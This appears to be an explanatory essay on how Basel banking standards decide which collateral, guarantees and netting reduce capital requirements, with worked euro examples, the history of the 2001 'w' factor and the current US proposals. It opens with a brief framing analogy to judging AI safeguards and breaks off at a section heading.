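# Basel eligibility rules and supervisory haircuts for credit-risk mitigation, and what they offer for judging AI safeguards

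## How bank capital rules work and what credit protection changes

Credit-risk mitigation is the banking term for collateral, guarantees, credit derivatives and netting agreements, which reduce or pass on the loss a lender would suffer if a borrower failed to pay. A bank with good protection on a loan may fund it with less capital than a bank with none. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standards on which arrangements count, under what conditions, and for how much of their stated value. Rules on value are needed because protection that looks complete when the parties sign can fall short when the borrower defaults. Pledged shares may have lost value, the guarantor may be in trouble too, or a court may refuse to enforce the pledge. People who assess AI systems face a comparable problem when they decide how much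 a safeguard, such as a filter against misuse, should count before anyone has proved its effect.

### From a loan to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is mainly the money its shareholders have put in and the profits it has kept, plus some long-term debt that takes losses before depositors do. When borrowers default, the losses come out of capital first, and depositors lose nothing until it runs out. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed that many banks had too little capital. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, published the United Kingdom's final Basel rules in *PS1/26* (2026). The policy statement says the crisis revealed requirements that were inadequate in some areas and a "worrying degree of variability" in the calculation of risk weights.

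A risk weight is a percentage that scales a loan by how risky the debtor is. Under the standardised approach, in which the rules and not the bank's own models supply the weights, the minimum requirement is a short multiplication:

minimum capital = exposure × risk weight × 8%

The exposure is the amount the bank could lose if the other party, the counterparty, fails to pay. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* chapter on individual exposures (CRE20) defines risk-weighted assets as exposure times risk weight, and the minimum capital is 8% of that figure. Banks measure the exposure net of specific provisions, so a bank that has set aside €5 million against expected losses on a €100 million loan weights only €95 million.

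Take a bank that lends €100 million in cash for four years to a company with a 100% risk weight. Its risk-weighted assets are €100 million and its minimum capital is €8 million. The loan has no protection yet. The same €100 million would require much less capital if the debtor were a highly rated government or bank:

| External credit rating | Risk weight, government | Capital on €100m | Risk weight, bank | Capital on €100m |
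|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA– | 0% | €0 | 20% | €1.6m |
| A+ to A– | 20% | €1.6m | 30% | €2.4m |
| BBB+ to BBB– | 50% | €4m | 50% | €4m |
| BB+ to B– | 100% | €8m | 100% | €8m |
| Below B– | 150% | €12m | 150% | €12m |

These weights apply in countries that let banks use credit ratings for regulatory purposes, and the bank column leaves out short-term claims, which mostly carry lower weights. National supervisors may also set a lower weight for their own government's debt in its own currency. Banks must also do their own due diligence on other banks. If that finds more risk than the rating implies, the weight moves up by at least one row, but due diligence can never lower it. The rules on credit protection are cautious in the same one-sided way.

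If the company defaulted and the bank recovered 60% of its money, the bank would lose €40 million, more than the €8 million of capital required against the loan. The 8% requirement makes sense only across a portfolio. A bank with a hundred such loans would hold €800 million, enough to cover twenty defaults of that severity. The 8% is also a minimum. Regulators add buffers, with a further surcharge for the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and most banks keep a margin above that.

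Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so capital costs a bank more than deposits. Suppose the difference is ten percentage points a year. The €8 million of capital then costs the bank €800,000 a year more than deposits would, and protection that halved the requirement would save €400,000. A bank would pay a guarantor or an insurer up to roughly that sum for the capital relief alone, even if it doubted that the protection would cover its losses, which is a good reason for supervisors rather than banks to decide which protection reduces the requirement.

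### Four kinds of protection

Collateral is property that the bank may seize and sell if the borrower defaults. The company in the example might pledge government bonds, or cash in an account at the lending bank. A guarantee is a promise by somebody else, such as a parent company or a government agency, to pay if the borrower does not.

A credit derivative does a similar job through a financial contract. The bank pays a regular fee to a protection seller, who must pay the bank if the borrower defaults or suffers another event named in the contract. The borrower need not be a party to the contract or even know about it. Finally, netting uses money the bank owes the borrower. If the company has €20 million on deposit with the bank, and the two have an enforceable agreement to set one debt against the other, the bank stands to lose €80 million instead of €100 million.

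Each form of credit protection reduces the bank's credit risk but leaves it with other risks. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* chapter on credit-risk mitigation (CRE22) says these include legal, operational, liquidity and market risks. A bank that lends against pledged shares, for instance, depends less on the borrower's cash flow and more on the stock market and the legal paperwork. If the bank manages these remaining risks badly, its supervisor may impose extra capital.

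### Where protection enters the calculation

Credit protection can change the risk weight or the exposure amount. For banks that use their own models, it can also change the loss given default, which is the share of an exposure that the bank loses when the borrower defaults.

Guarantees and credit derivatives change the risk weight. Suppose a bank with a 20% risk weight guarantees €60 million of the example loan. The lender applies the guarantor's weight to that part, a method called substitution, and the company's 100% weight to the other €40 million. Risk-weighted assets fall to €52 million (€12 million plus €40 million), and minimum capital falls from €8 million to €4.16 million. The simple approach to collateral works the same way, but uses the risk weight of the pledged security instead of the guarantor's.

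Netting reduces the exposure, and so does collateral under the alternative method, the comprehensive approach. The company's 100% weight stays the same. The rules apply a haircut to the collateral, a percentage taken off its value to allow for price falls before a sale. If €60 million remains after the haircut, the exposure falls to €40 million and the minimum capital to €3.2 million. This is more relief than a €60 million guarantee at a 20% weight would give, but the bank would need collateral worth more than €60 million before the haircut to get it.

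Loss given default matters under the internal ratings-based approach, in which a bank with its supervisor's permission uses its own estimates of some risk inputs. For loans to companies the capital requirement per euro of exposure is:

K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × maturity factor

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, LGD is the loss given default, R is a correlation that the rules fix as a function of PD, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term in the square brackets estimates the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The formula then subtracts the share expected to default in an average year, because provisions are supposed to cover those losses.

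Suppose the example loan has a PD of 1% and an LGD of 40%, which the Basel text sets for ordinary senior loans to non-financial companies when the bank does not estimate its own. R is then about 0.19. About 14% of such borrowers would default in the bad year, which leaves 13% after subtracting the PD, and the factor for a four-year loan is about 1.52. K is therefore 7.9%, or €7.9 million, which is close to the standardised figure by coincidence. K is proportional to LGD, so collateral that cut LGD to 20% would halve the requirement to about €4 million, even though the borrower would be just as likely to default. Basel III limits how much a bank can gain from its models overall by requiring its total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give.

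A few general conditions apply to every kind of protection under the standardised approach. According to the Basel Committee, a loan with protection may never require more capital than an identical loan without it, so a guarantor with a higher risk weight than the borrower leaves the requirement unchanged. The bank may not count the same protection twice. If a credit-rating agency has already raised a bond's rating because a parent company guarantees it, the bank cannot use the higher rating and also claim the guarantee. Where several kinds of protection cover one loan, the bank has to split the loan and calculate each part separately. If collateral covers €30 million of the example loan and a guarantee covers €20 million, the bank makes three calculations, including one for the €50 million with no cover. The bank also has to meet the Committee's disclosure standard before it gets any capital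 relief.

### The order of the work

A bank first checks that its protection is legally enforceable, because a pledge that no court will enforce is worthless however good the securities are. It then checks eligibility, meaning whether the rules accept the type of collateral or the guarantor. For collateral, it next chooses between the simple and the comprehensive approach. The Committee requires it to use the same approach across its banking book, the part of its business that it holds and does not trade.

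Under the comprehensive approach, the bank then applies haircuts. Next it adjusts for mismatches, where the protection ends before the loan does or is in another currency, and then it does the multiplication. The early steps are mostly pass or fail, while haircuts and mismatches usually reduce the credit for the protection gradually, so a failure at the start makes the later arithmetic irrelevant.

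### Who writes the rules, and where they apply

The Basel Committee's members agree on standards, which have no legal force until national authorities, or the European Union for its member states, turn them into binding rules, often with changes.

Basel I, the accord of 1988, introduced the 8% minimum and recognised very little protection. It accepted cash, securities from governments in the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and from certain development banks, and guarantees from a similarly short list of public bodies and banks. Basel II, in 2004, greatly widened the list, adding gold, rated company bonds, shares in the main stock indices and credit derivatives. It also introduced haircuts to discount the riskier collateral, and let banks with permission estimate the haircuts themselves. Basel III, which the Committee agreed in stages between 2010 and 2017, kept most of the wider list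 but ended banks' own haircut estimates.

The Committee's current chapter on credit-risk mitigation took effect on 1 January 2023. An amended version, which includes a technical change on hedges of counterparty credit risk, will take effect on 1 November 2028.

Most of the final Basel III package has applied in the European Union since 1 January 2025, but the part on trading risk was postponed. The United Kingdom will follow on 1 January 2027. In January 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority delayed the UK date by a year, citing uncertainty over when other major jurisdictions would adopt the standards, as well as competitiveness and growth.

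Much of that uncertainty concerned the United States. American regulators published a first draft in July 2023 that would have raised capital requirements by as much as 20%, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report. On 19 March 2026 they replaced it with three proposals that would lower requirements. Federal Reserve staff estimate that requirements for common equity, the strictest form of capital, would fall by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next tier and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to put the proposals out for comment, with Governor Michael Barr against. In a speech a week earlier, the Federal Reserve (2026) said banks would keep their capacity to absorb losses under the new framework.

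The American proposals would change the starting figure for the example loan, before any protection is counted. According to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a memo from the law firm Simpson Thacher, banks with at least $700 billion in assets would give a company a 65% weight if their internal ratings put it at investment grade, and 100% otherwise. The minimum capital on the €100 million loan would be €5.2 million or €8 million, respectively. Smaller banks would mostly use a flat 95% weight instead of today's 100%, which would make the minimum €7.6 million.

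The proposals would also narrow the ways in which protection can help. Today the largest American banks calculate their requirement twice, once with standardised weights and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains that the proposals would remove the model-based calculation, so protection could no longer reduce a bank's requirement by lowering its estimate of loss given default. Haircuts would come from the rulebook, as in Basel III. The proposals are more generous on credit-linked notes, which are securities whose holders lose money if the bank's loans default. They would write into the rules that a bank may count the cash it has raised from investors through these notes.

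None of this was final in early December 2026. *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026), a Reuters report, said that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year. News coverage up to 4 December did not mention one. Portfolio adds that bankers and lawyers no longer expect major changes to the text, though banks were still asking for some, including to the capital required against credit lines they can cancel at any time. The start date is less clear. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) pointed out in May that the proposal had no compliance deadline, which makes it harder for banks' risk teams to get the money and staff to begin.

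## Checking that the protection is legally sound and independent of the borrower

Before a bank can use protection to reduce its capital requirement, the protection has to pass several tests that involve no arithmetic and are the same for collateral, guarantees, credit derivatives and netting. The Basel Committee wants protection that courts will enforce, that keeps its value when the borrower gets into trouble, and that the bank has not already counted elsewhere. In the running example, an unenforceable pledge would raise the minimum capital from €3.2 million back to €8 million.

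### Enforceable in every relevant country

The documents must bind all the parties, and the bank must be able to enforce them in every relevant jurisdiction. The Committee does not list which jurisdictions are relevant, and one loan can involve several. Suppose a French bank lends to a Brazilian company under an English-law contract, and the company pledges bonds held in a Luxembourg account. English law decides whether the contract is valid. Luxembourg law will usually decide whether the pledge gives the bank a right over the bonds that other creditors have to respect. If the company goes bankrupt, a Brazilian court will probably run the proceedings and may make the bank wait before selling the bonds.

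Bankruptcy law causes most of the difficulty. A bankruptcy court tries to keep a business alive or divide what is left fairly, and both are harder if a lender takes the best assets on the first day. Many countries therefore freeze creditors' claims for a time, or let an administrator reverse a pledge that the company granted shortly before it failed. A contract that was enforceable for years can fail when the borrower goes bankrupt, which is when the bank needs it.

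Banks meet the test with written legal opinions, usually one for each country involved. A law firm there states whether the contract is valid, whether the bank must register its right over the collateral, whether it can sell the collateral without a court order, and what a bankruptcy administrator could do to stop the sale. Opinions also rest on assumptions, such as that the borrower is an ordinary company and not an insurer or a public body, to which special bankruptcy rules may apply. The bank's own lawyers have to check that each deal fits those assumptions, because otherwise the opinion doesn't cover it.

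Buying separate legal opinions for thousands of contracts would be expensive, so the industry shares them. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body for derivatives, publishes a standard master contract and commissions opinions from law firms in dozens of countries on whether its netting terms would be enforceable if one party went bankrupt. The International Capital Market Association does the same for its standard repo contract. Members rely on these opinions for the standard wording and pay for extra advice only when they change it.

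The Basel Committee has become less specific about the paperwork over time. An early proposal for what became Basel II called for a "robust legal opinion" behind any collateral, according to GlobalCapital's *The Basel Proposals*. The Committee's January 2001 consultation paper, *The Standardised Approach to Credit Risk*, went further and would have required banks to get opinions for all relevant jurisdictions and update them at suitable intervals, such as every year. The Committee now asks for "sufficient legal review" and a "well-founded legal basis", with further review as necessary. A bank could meet that with its own lawyers' analysis for a simple domestic pledge. The drawback is that a supervisor can no longer just check the date on an opinion. The Committee has kept the same wording in the version that takes effect in 2028.

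Sometimes the law is too unsettled for lawyers to give a clean opinion. In August 1982 Lombard-Wall, a New York dealer in government securities that had borrowed through repos, filed for bankruptcy. In a repo, one party sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back later at a slightly higher price. Many repo lenders believed they owned the securities and could sell them at once if the dealer failed. The bankruptcy judge decided that Lombard-Wall's repos were really secured loans, which put the securities under the automatic stay, the freeze that American law imposes on creditors. The securities themselves were sound, but the lenders could not sell them without the court's permission. Congress settled the matter in 1984 by amending the bankruptcy code so that lenders in repos on Treasury and federal agency securities could sell them immediately.

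China dealt with a comparable doubt about derivatives more recently. Its bankruptcy law had no clear provision on whether an administrator must respect an agreement that combines all the trades between two parties into one sum when either defaults. The Futures and Derivatives Law, in force since 1 August 2022, protects such agreements in bankruptcy. In both countries, the statute could give a bank a much firmer legal basis without any change in its contract, counterparty or collateral. That is why the Committee requires banks to keep reviewing the law after they sign.

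### Being able to seize and sell in time

A bank's right to collateral must be enforceable, and it must also produce cash quickly. The haircuts in the comprehensive approach are sized for a bank that can close out and sell within a fixed number of business days, for example 20 for a secured loan whose collateral the bank revalues daily. If the bank has to litigate for two years before it can sell, the haircut is far too small.

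The Basel Committee therefore requires a legal mechanism that lets the bank sell or take possession of the collateral in a timely manner if the counterparty defaults or goes bankrupt, or if the custodian, the firm that keeps the securities, goes bankrupt. The bank must also meet local legal requirements for obtaining and keeping this right. The two common arrangements are a pledge and a title transfer. Under a pledge, the borrower still owns the securities and the bank has a claim on them. In many countries the bank must register this claim so that other lenders can see it. Under a title transfer, the bank becomes the owner and promises to return equivalent securities when the borrower repays. It then has nothing to seize on default, but it depends on its right to set the value of the securities against the unpaid debt, so its lawyers have to examine that right.

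Banks also need a procedure for selling the collateral. A contract may require the bank to send a formal notice and wait a few days before it can declare a default. If the bank skips this step and sells on the first day, the borrower's administrator may challenge the sale in court, even if the pledge was valid.

Where the two sides exchange collateral as prices move, under a margin agreement, the Committee requires the bank to have enough resources to run the process properly. It judges this by how promptly and accurately the bank asks for more collateral and how quickly it responds when the other side asks. If collateral falls in value by €5 million on Monday and the counterparty fails on Thursday, before the bank has asked for more, €5 million of the exposure has no cover. The bank must also monitor how volatile and liquid the collateral is, how much of it is of one type, what happens when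 it reuses collateral it has received, and which rights it gives up over collateral it has posted to others.

When a custodian holds the collateral, the bank must take reasonable steps to ensure that the custodian keeps it separate from the custodian's own assets. If the custodian mixed the two and then failed, the bank could become one more creditor of the custodian. Courts can take years to decide what belongs to whom, as they did for some clients of Lehman Brothers' London business after the firm collapsed in 2008.

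### Why a borrower's own bonds do not count

Suppose the company in the example pledges €60 million of its own bonds. The pledge might be legally sound, and while the company is healthy, the bank could sell the bonds for close to €60 million. But the bank will want to sell them only after the company defaults. By then they will trade at whatever investors expect to recover from the bankruptcy, perhaps 30 cents on the euro, which would make the pledge worth €18 million. If the company had pledged government bonds instead, they would still be worth about €60 million.

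A haircut would not catch this, because it allows only for ordinary price movements. With a 1% probability of default, the expected value of the company's bonds is 0.99 × €60 million + 0.01 × €18 million, or €59.58 million. That is an average loss of only 0.7%, but the bonds lose 70% if the company defaults, which is when the bank needs them. A lender needs to know what collateral will be worth if the borrower defaults, and for collateral tied to the borrower, this can be very different from its average value.

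Under the Basel Committee's rules, the credit quality of the counterparty must not have a material positive correlation with the protection, and securities issued by the counterparty or any related entity are ineligible. Traders call this kind of correlation wrong-way risk. In 2001 the Committee applied the test only to the value of the collateral, but the current wording also covers the residual risks that protection creates. For instance, if a sister company of the borrower acts as custodian, the group's collapse may make even excellent collateral hard to get hold of.

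The Committee does not define "material", and the rule is much easier to apply to the borrower's own bonds than to other collateral. An airline might pledge shares in another airline, or a property developer might offer the bonds of a local bank that lends mostly to property developers. In both cases one shock could damage the borrower and the collateral together, but there is no official correlation figure above which the bank must refuse the collateral. The bank has to judge for itself, and it has a reason to be lenient because refusing the collateral raises its capital requirement.

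A bank with a guarantee loses money only if the borrower and the guarantor both default. If the borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting in a given year, the guarantor has a 0.1% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that both default that year is one in 100,000. Substitution ignores this and treats the loan as if the bank had lent directly to the guarantor, whose chance of default is a hundred times higher than the chance of both defaulting. In preparing the 2001 paper, the Basel Committee examined proxies for correlation that might have justified a discount. It found none that was both prudent and simple, and it feared that banks would exploit them, so it gave no credit for the effect. As a result, a bank loses all credit if its protection is clearly tied to the borrower, but gets nothing extra for complete independence. I think that is sensible if the alternative is a formula built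 on correlations that nobody can estimate well.

### Counting protection once and controlling the risks it adds

The ban on double counting can substantially raise the capital a lender must hold. For example, a lender might own a €100 million bond issued by a bank whose own rating would give the bond a 50% risk weight. The bond is backed by collateral worth €60 million after haircuts, and because of that collateral a rating agency places it in the A band, which carries a 30% risk weight. The minimum capital is €2.4 million. If the lender also subtracted the €60 million from its exposure, it would hold only €0.96 million, because the same collateral would have reduced both the risk weight and the exposure. The Basel Committee also bars ratings that cover only the repayment of principal, since these leave out the risk that the lender never receives its interest.

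Capital relief also depends on disclosure. Under the 2001 proposals, a bank would have published how much of its lending was backed by collateral or netting, its risk-weighted assets with and without that protection, and how it monitored collateral values. Investors could then have seen how much the bank's capital ratio relied on its protection working.

The Committee calls the legal, operational and other risks that remain after a bank obtains protection "residual risks", and the 2001 paper outlines how banks should control them. Loan officers should keep assessing the borrower's ability to repay, even when the collateral looks ample. The bank's systems should track where collateral is, including any it has lent to others. A bank might cap how much collateral it accepts from one issuer. It should also plan for its protection expiring, since it will then be fully exposed and may be unable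 to buy a replacement.

### The w factor

Even a careful bank can lose its protection to a surprising judgment or a flaw that no lawyer noticed. In the same 2001 paper the Basel Committee proposed to charge for this. It separated the danger that collateral sells for less than expected from the danger that the bank cannot establish its right to it, or that it proves worthless. Haircuts covered the fall in price. To cover the possibility of getting nothing, the Committee proposed a flat factor called w and set it at 0.15. For collateral the formula was:

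risk-weighted assets = r × max[E − (1 − w) × C, w × E]

Here r is the borrower's risk weight, E is the exposure and C is the value of the collateral after haircuts. The factor takes 15% off the collateral, and it also sets a floor, because the risk-weighted assets can never fall below 15% of what they would be with no protection. For a loan with a full guarantee or credit derivative, the risk weight became w × r + (1 − w) × g, where g is the weight of the protection provider. These are the results for the €100 million loan to a company with a 100% weight:

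| Protection | Minimum capital without w | Minimum capital as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | €8m | €8m |
| €60m of collateral after haircuts | €3.2m | €3.92m |
| €100m of collateral after haircuts | €0 | €1.2m |
| €200m of collateral after haircuts | €0 | €1.2m |
| Full guarantee from a bank with a 20% weight | €1.6m | €1.6m |
| Full credit derivative from the same bank | €1.6m | €2.56m |

The last two rows differ because the Committee set w at zero for guarantees from governments, central banks and banks, and at 0.15 for all credit derivatives. It also allowed zero for certain repos in government securities, provided the parties remargined daily, used standard documents and met several other conditions. The Committee used the government repo market as its benchmark because the securities were easy to sell and the documents were well tested. Nineteen years earlier, Lombard-Wall's lenders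 had been unable to sell the securities they held under repos.

In its explanation of w, the Committee said it wanted to keep banks interested in the quality of the borrower as well as the collateral, and it pointed to uncertainty about new documents that few courts had examined. It gave no loss data for the 15% figure. Conrad Bahlke, a lawyer at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, explained in GlobalCapital's *Credit Derivatives & Synthetic Securitizations Under The Basel Proposal* that w was meant to reflect how far courts had upheld the documents in practice.

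Banks strongly disliked the proposal, and more than 40 derivatives professionals and three trade bodies met in London to plan a response, according to GlobalCapital's *Credit Derivatives Players Unite Against Basel Detail*. Hermann Watzinger of Merrill Lynch argued there that if credit derivatives work, banks should not need extra capital behind them, and if they do not work, they are useless and their price will show it. Richard Boulton, a British regulator who sat on the Committee's credit-risk mitigation group, replied that bank guarantees had a long record, while credit derivatives were new and their documents were still changing, and that the banks would have to prove the proposal wrong. Watzinger was still calling w "a killer" when the formal responses came in, according to GlobalCapital's *Banks Fire Broadside At Basel Accord*.

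Watzinger's point about prices is weak, since banks will pay for capital relief even when they doubt the protection. The industry had a better argument, that haircuts and the new capital charge for operational risk already covered the same danger, according to *Basel scraps 'w' charge from pillar 1*, a report in the trade magazine Risk. This argument is only partly right about haircuts, which allow for price falls and poor liquidity but not for a void pledge. It is more convincing about the operational risk charge, because Basel II defines operational risk to include legal risk.

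ISDA added that losses on repos and credit derivatives had been minimal and the contracts had proved enforceable. That was some evidence, but it came from a short history with few large defaults. The Committee gave the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. A group of banks rescued the fund, so its lenders never had to sell all their collateral at once, and the episode did not test how well the contracts would have protected them.

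The Committee received more than 250 comments on the whole package (Basel Committee, *Update on the New Basel Capital Accord*, 2001). ISDA's main submission alone ran to 105 pages (list of responses in Basel Committee, *Basel II*, 2001). On 21 September 2001 the Committee's Capital Group gave way. It still described residual risks as a serious concern, but it proposed moving them out of the minimum requirement and into supervisory review, where each bank's supervisor examines its controls and can demand more capital (Basel Committee, *Update on work on the New Basel Capital Accord*, 2001). The group thought this would be simpler, more practical and sensitive to risk, and noted that the Committee already treated interest-rate risk on ordinary lending the same way. ISDA later told the Committee that it particularly welcomed the change. The present rule on residual risks follows the same approach,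 with no standard charge.

### Pass or fail, or a flat discount

The 2001 paper would have applied w in addition to the legal test, so banks would have had to obtain legal opinions and still face the 15% charge. That is why ISDA complained, in Bahlke's account, of a "legal charge" that ignored its work on enforceable contracts. The legal test and w have different weaknesses, which are easy to see in a bank with a hundred loans like the one in the example.

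Suppose collateral fully covers all hundred loans. With w, the bank holds €1.2 million of capital against each loan, or €120 million in total. If 15 of the pledges turn out to be void for unrelated reasons, the bank should have held €8 million against each of those 15 loans, which also comes to €120 million. A flat discount works well here because the bank has roughly enough capital to cover all the void pledges, even though it cannot know which ones they are.

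Now suppose all hundred loans use the same standard pledge. If a court voids its central clause, the bank should have held €800 million. If the court upholds the clause, the bank needed to hold nothing for this risk. The €120 million is wrong either way. Legal risk in finance is often like this because banks use standard contracts so widely. A shared contract gets more scrutiny than a private one, but a flaw in it affects everyone who uses it.

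A pass-or-fail test suits a question that lawyers can largely answer in advance. It gives the bank a strong reason to get the contract right, because a single defect removes all the capital relief. But every contract that passes receives full credit, whether courts have upheld it repeatedly or a law firm has only concluded that they probably would. A supervisor who came to doubt a widely used standard contract might well hesitate to fail it, because that would raise capital requirements at many banks on the same day.

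Where its doubts were greater, the Committee refused recognition outright. In 2001 it would not recognise netting across different types of product, because the legal position had not been tested enough in many countries. The w factor was for protection that had passed the legal test but had little history, and a temporary discount is reasonable for such protection. The proposal was weaker on how the discount would end, because it applied 15% to every credit derivative, however well its documents had stood up, and did not say what record would bring the figure down to zero.

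## Deciding which collateral counts, and the simple approach

Even a legally enforceable pledge reduces the capital requirement only if the Basel Committee accepts the asset behind it. The Committee's list covers financial collateral, meaning cash, gold and securities. It excludes a company's factories, unsold goods and unpaid invoices, although these may be most of what the company owns. Loans secured on property have their own risk weights, and banks using the internal ratings-based approach can count some physical assets and invoices.

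Where national law lets regulators rely on credit ratings, a bank may count these assets:

| Collateral | Condition | Simple approach | Comprehensive approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and certificates of deposit | Held at, or issued by, the lending bank | Yes | Yes |
| Gold | None | Yes | Yes |
| Government bonds | BB– or better | Yes | Yes |
| Bonds of companies, banks and others | BBB– or better | Yes | Yes |
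| Short-term debt | A-3/P-3 or better | Yes | Yes |
| Unrated bank bonds | Six conditions, described below | Yes | Yes |
| Shares and convertible bonds in a main index | None | Yes | Yes |
| Other shares and convertible bonds | Listed on a recognised exchange | No | Yes |
| Investment funds | Public daily price, and only eligible assets inside | Yes | Yes |

The Committee does not explain its cut-offs in the chapter, but most of them make sense for a lender who will sell the collateral only after the borrower has defaulted. That lender needs a reliable price, a quick buyer, and a collateral issuer that has not also defaulted.

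### The reasoning behind the list

Cash in an account at the lending bank is the best collateral because the bank already owes the borrower that money and can keep it without having to sell anything. The same goes for certificates of deposit that the bank issued and cash it has raised from investors through credit-linked notes. If the borrower's deposit is at another bank, the lender depends on that bank staying solvent. The Committee then requires an open, unconditional and irrevocable pledge, and gives the covered part of the loan the other bank's risk weight.

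Gold has no issuer that could default, and dealers trade it worldwide. Its price swings more than that of most bonds, however.

BBB– is the lowest investment-grade rating. Many pension funds and insurers avoid bonds below it, so a bank trying to sell BB-rated company bonds in a recession would find fewer buyers. The threshold for governments is three notches lower, probably because government bonds are usually the most heavily traded securities in a country, and because a government can repay them by raising taxes or, if it borrows in its own currency, creating money. The lower threshold also helps banks in poorer countries. Where the government has a BB rating, few local companies are rated higher, so a BBB– threshold for all issuers would leave local banks with almost no eligible bonds.

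With a threshold like this, a bank can go from full recognition to none after only a small rise in the chance of default, such as when an agency cuts the pledged company bonds from BBB– to BB+. Agencies downgrade the most companies in recessions, so banks lose the capital relief when their capital is already under strain. The Committee makes the change more gradual for government bonds, which stay eligible between BB+ and BB– at a larger haircut.

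The Committee accepts an unrated bond as collateral if a bank issued it, a recognised exchange lists it and it is senior debt, which ranks ahead of subordinated debt in a bankruptcy. Every rated bond of the same rank from that issuer must also have at least BBB–, or A-3/P-3 if it is short-term. The lender must have no information suggesting that the unrated bond deserves a lower rating, and the supervisor must be sufficiently confident that the bond is easy to sell. In effect, the lender infers a rating from the issuer's other bonds.

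Shares in a main index, such as the S&P 500, have many buyers every day, but their place on the list of eligible collateral is of little use under the simple approach. Basel III sets a risk weight of 250% for most shares, after a phase-in, and only 150% for even the riskiest ordinary company, so replacing the borrower's weight with the shares' weight would never help the bank. Pledged shares reduce the capital requirement only under the comprehensive approach, which is also the only approach where the Basel Committee accepts shares outside the main indices.

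A fund qualifies if it publishes a price every day and may invest only in assets on the list. It may use derivatives only to hedge those investments. Without these limits, a borrower could put ineligible assets into a fund and pledge the fund's units instead.

### Countries that do not use credit ratings

Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told US regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. The Basel Committee therefore keeps a separate list of eligible collateral for countries that bar the use of ratings. Cash, gold, main-index shares and funds qualify on both lists, but the tests for bonds are different.

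In these countries a bank may count government bonds of any credit quality. It may also count bonds of banks in Grade A, the best of the three grades that lenders assign to other banks when they cannot use ratings. Bonds of other issuers count if the issuer is "investment grade", which here means that the lender itself judges the issuer well able to pay its debts whatever the state of the economy. Securitisations, which are bonds backed by a pool of loans, qualify if their risk weight is below 100%. For all of these, the supervisor must be sufficiently confident that the market is liquid.

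The separate list avoids dependence on rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate, but it relies more on the lender, which gains if the collateral counts. The supervisor's check on liquidity only partly limits this problem, because a bond can trade actively until the week its issuer fails.

### Why resecuritisations are excluded

In a securitisation, investors hold slices of a loan pool that take losses in a fixed order. A resecuritisation pools such slices and divides the pool again. The Committee bars resecuritisations as collateral in every country. It gives no reason in the chapter, but one strong reason is that they multiply errors.

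Suppose a hundred mortgage pools each have a slice that absorbs losses between 5% and 10% of the pool, and a resecuritisation buys all hundred slices. The slices lose nothing if each pool loses 5%, but if each loses 10%, the whole resecuritisation is worthless, including the senior part, which is paid first and probably had a top rating. Underestimating mortgage losses by five percentage points can therefore wipe out the entire value. The senior part is safe only if the pools do badly at different times, but a national fall in house prices hits them together. Such securities caused some of the largest bank losses of the crisis, and banks could not find buyers when they wanted to sell.

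A haircut large enough to cover that outcome would be close to 100%, so excluding the product costs very little accuracy.

### How the simple approach works

The simple approach substitutes the collateral's risk weight for the borrower's on the part of the loan that the collateral covers. The pledge must last at least as long as the loan. A three-year pledge on a four-year loan gets no credit, whereas the comprehensive approach would give it partial credit. The bank measures coverage by the collateral's current market value, which it must update at least every six months. The collateral's risk weight is the one the bank would use if it owned the asset, generally with a minimum of 20%. The rest of the loan keeps the borrower's weight.

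In the running example, the company owes €100 million, has a 100% weight, and pledges €60 million of A-rated corporate bonds with a 50% weight:

risk-weighted assets = €60m × 50% + €40m × 100% = €70m

minimum capital = €70m × 8% = €5.6m

Without the pledge, the bank would need €8 million. Other collateral with the same market value gives these results:

| €60m of collateral | Weight on the covered part | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital |
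|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at the lending bank, same currency | 0% | €40m | €3.2m |
| AAA government bonds | 20% (the floor) | €52m | €4.16m |
| A-rated bank bonds | 30% | €58m | €4.64m |
| A-rated corporate bonds | 50% | €70m | €5.6m |
| BBB-rated corporate bonds | 75% | €85m | €6.8m |
| BB-rated government bonds | 100% | €100m | €8m |

The last row shows that eligible collateral can fail to lower the bank's capital requirement. A BB-rated government bond has the same 100% weight as the borrower, so it would lower the requirement only for a borrower with a higher weight. The Basel Committee allows supervisors that give their own government's domestic-currency debt a lower weight to extend that weight to collateral. Bonds of a BBB-rated government would normally get a 50% weight. With a 0% domestic weight, the bank would use the 20% floor instead, and the requirement in the example would fall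 from €5.6 million to €4.16 million.

Risk weights measure the chance that an issuer fails to pay, but they are a poor guide to how far the price of its bonds may fall in the meantime. A one-year bond and a thirty-year bond from the same AA-rated company have the same weight, although a rise in interest rates barely changes the price of the first and can greatly reduce the price of the second. Long-dated United States government bonds lost around 30% in 2022, when nobody seriously doubted that the government would pay. A bank using the simple approach could also go almost six months before it recorded such a fall.

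The simple approach is still stricter than the comprehensive approach for most collateral. For the A-rated corporate bonds in the example, the comprehensive approach would require less than €5 million of capital even at the largest haircut for such bonds, provided the bank revalued them daily. The simple approach mainly suits banks that hold little collateral and do not want to build systems for daily valuation.

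Current American rules also require collateral other than gold to be in the same currency as the loan. The American proposals of March 2026 would allow collateral in a different currency under the simple approach.

### What the 20% floor does

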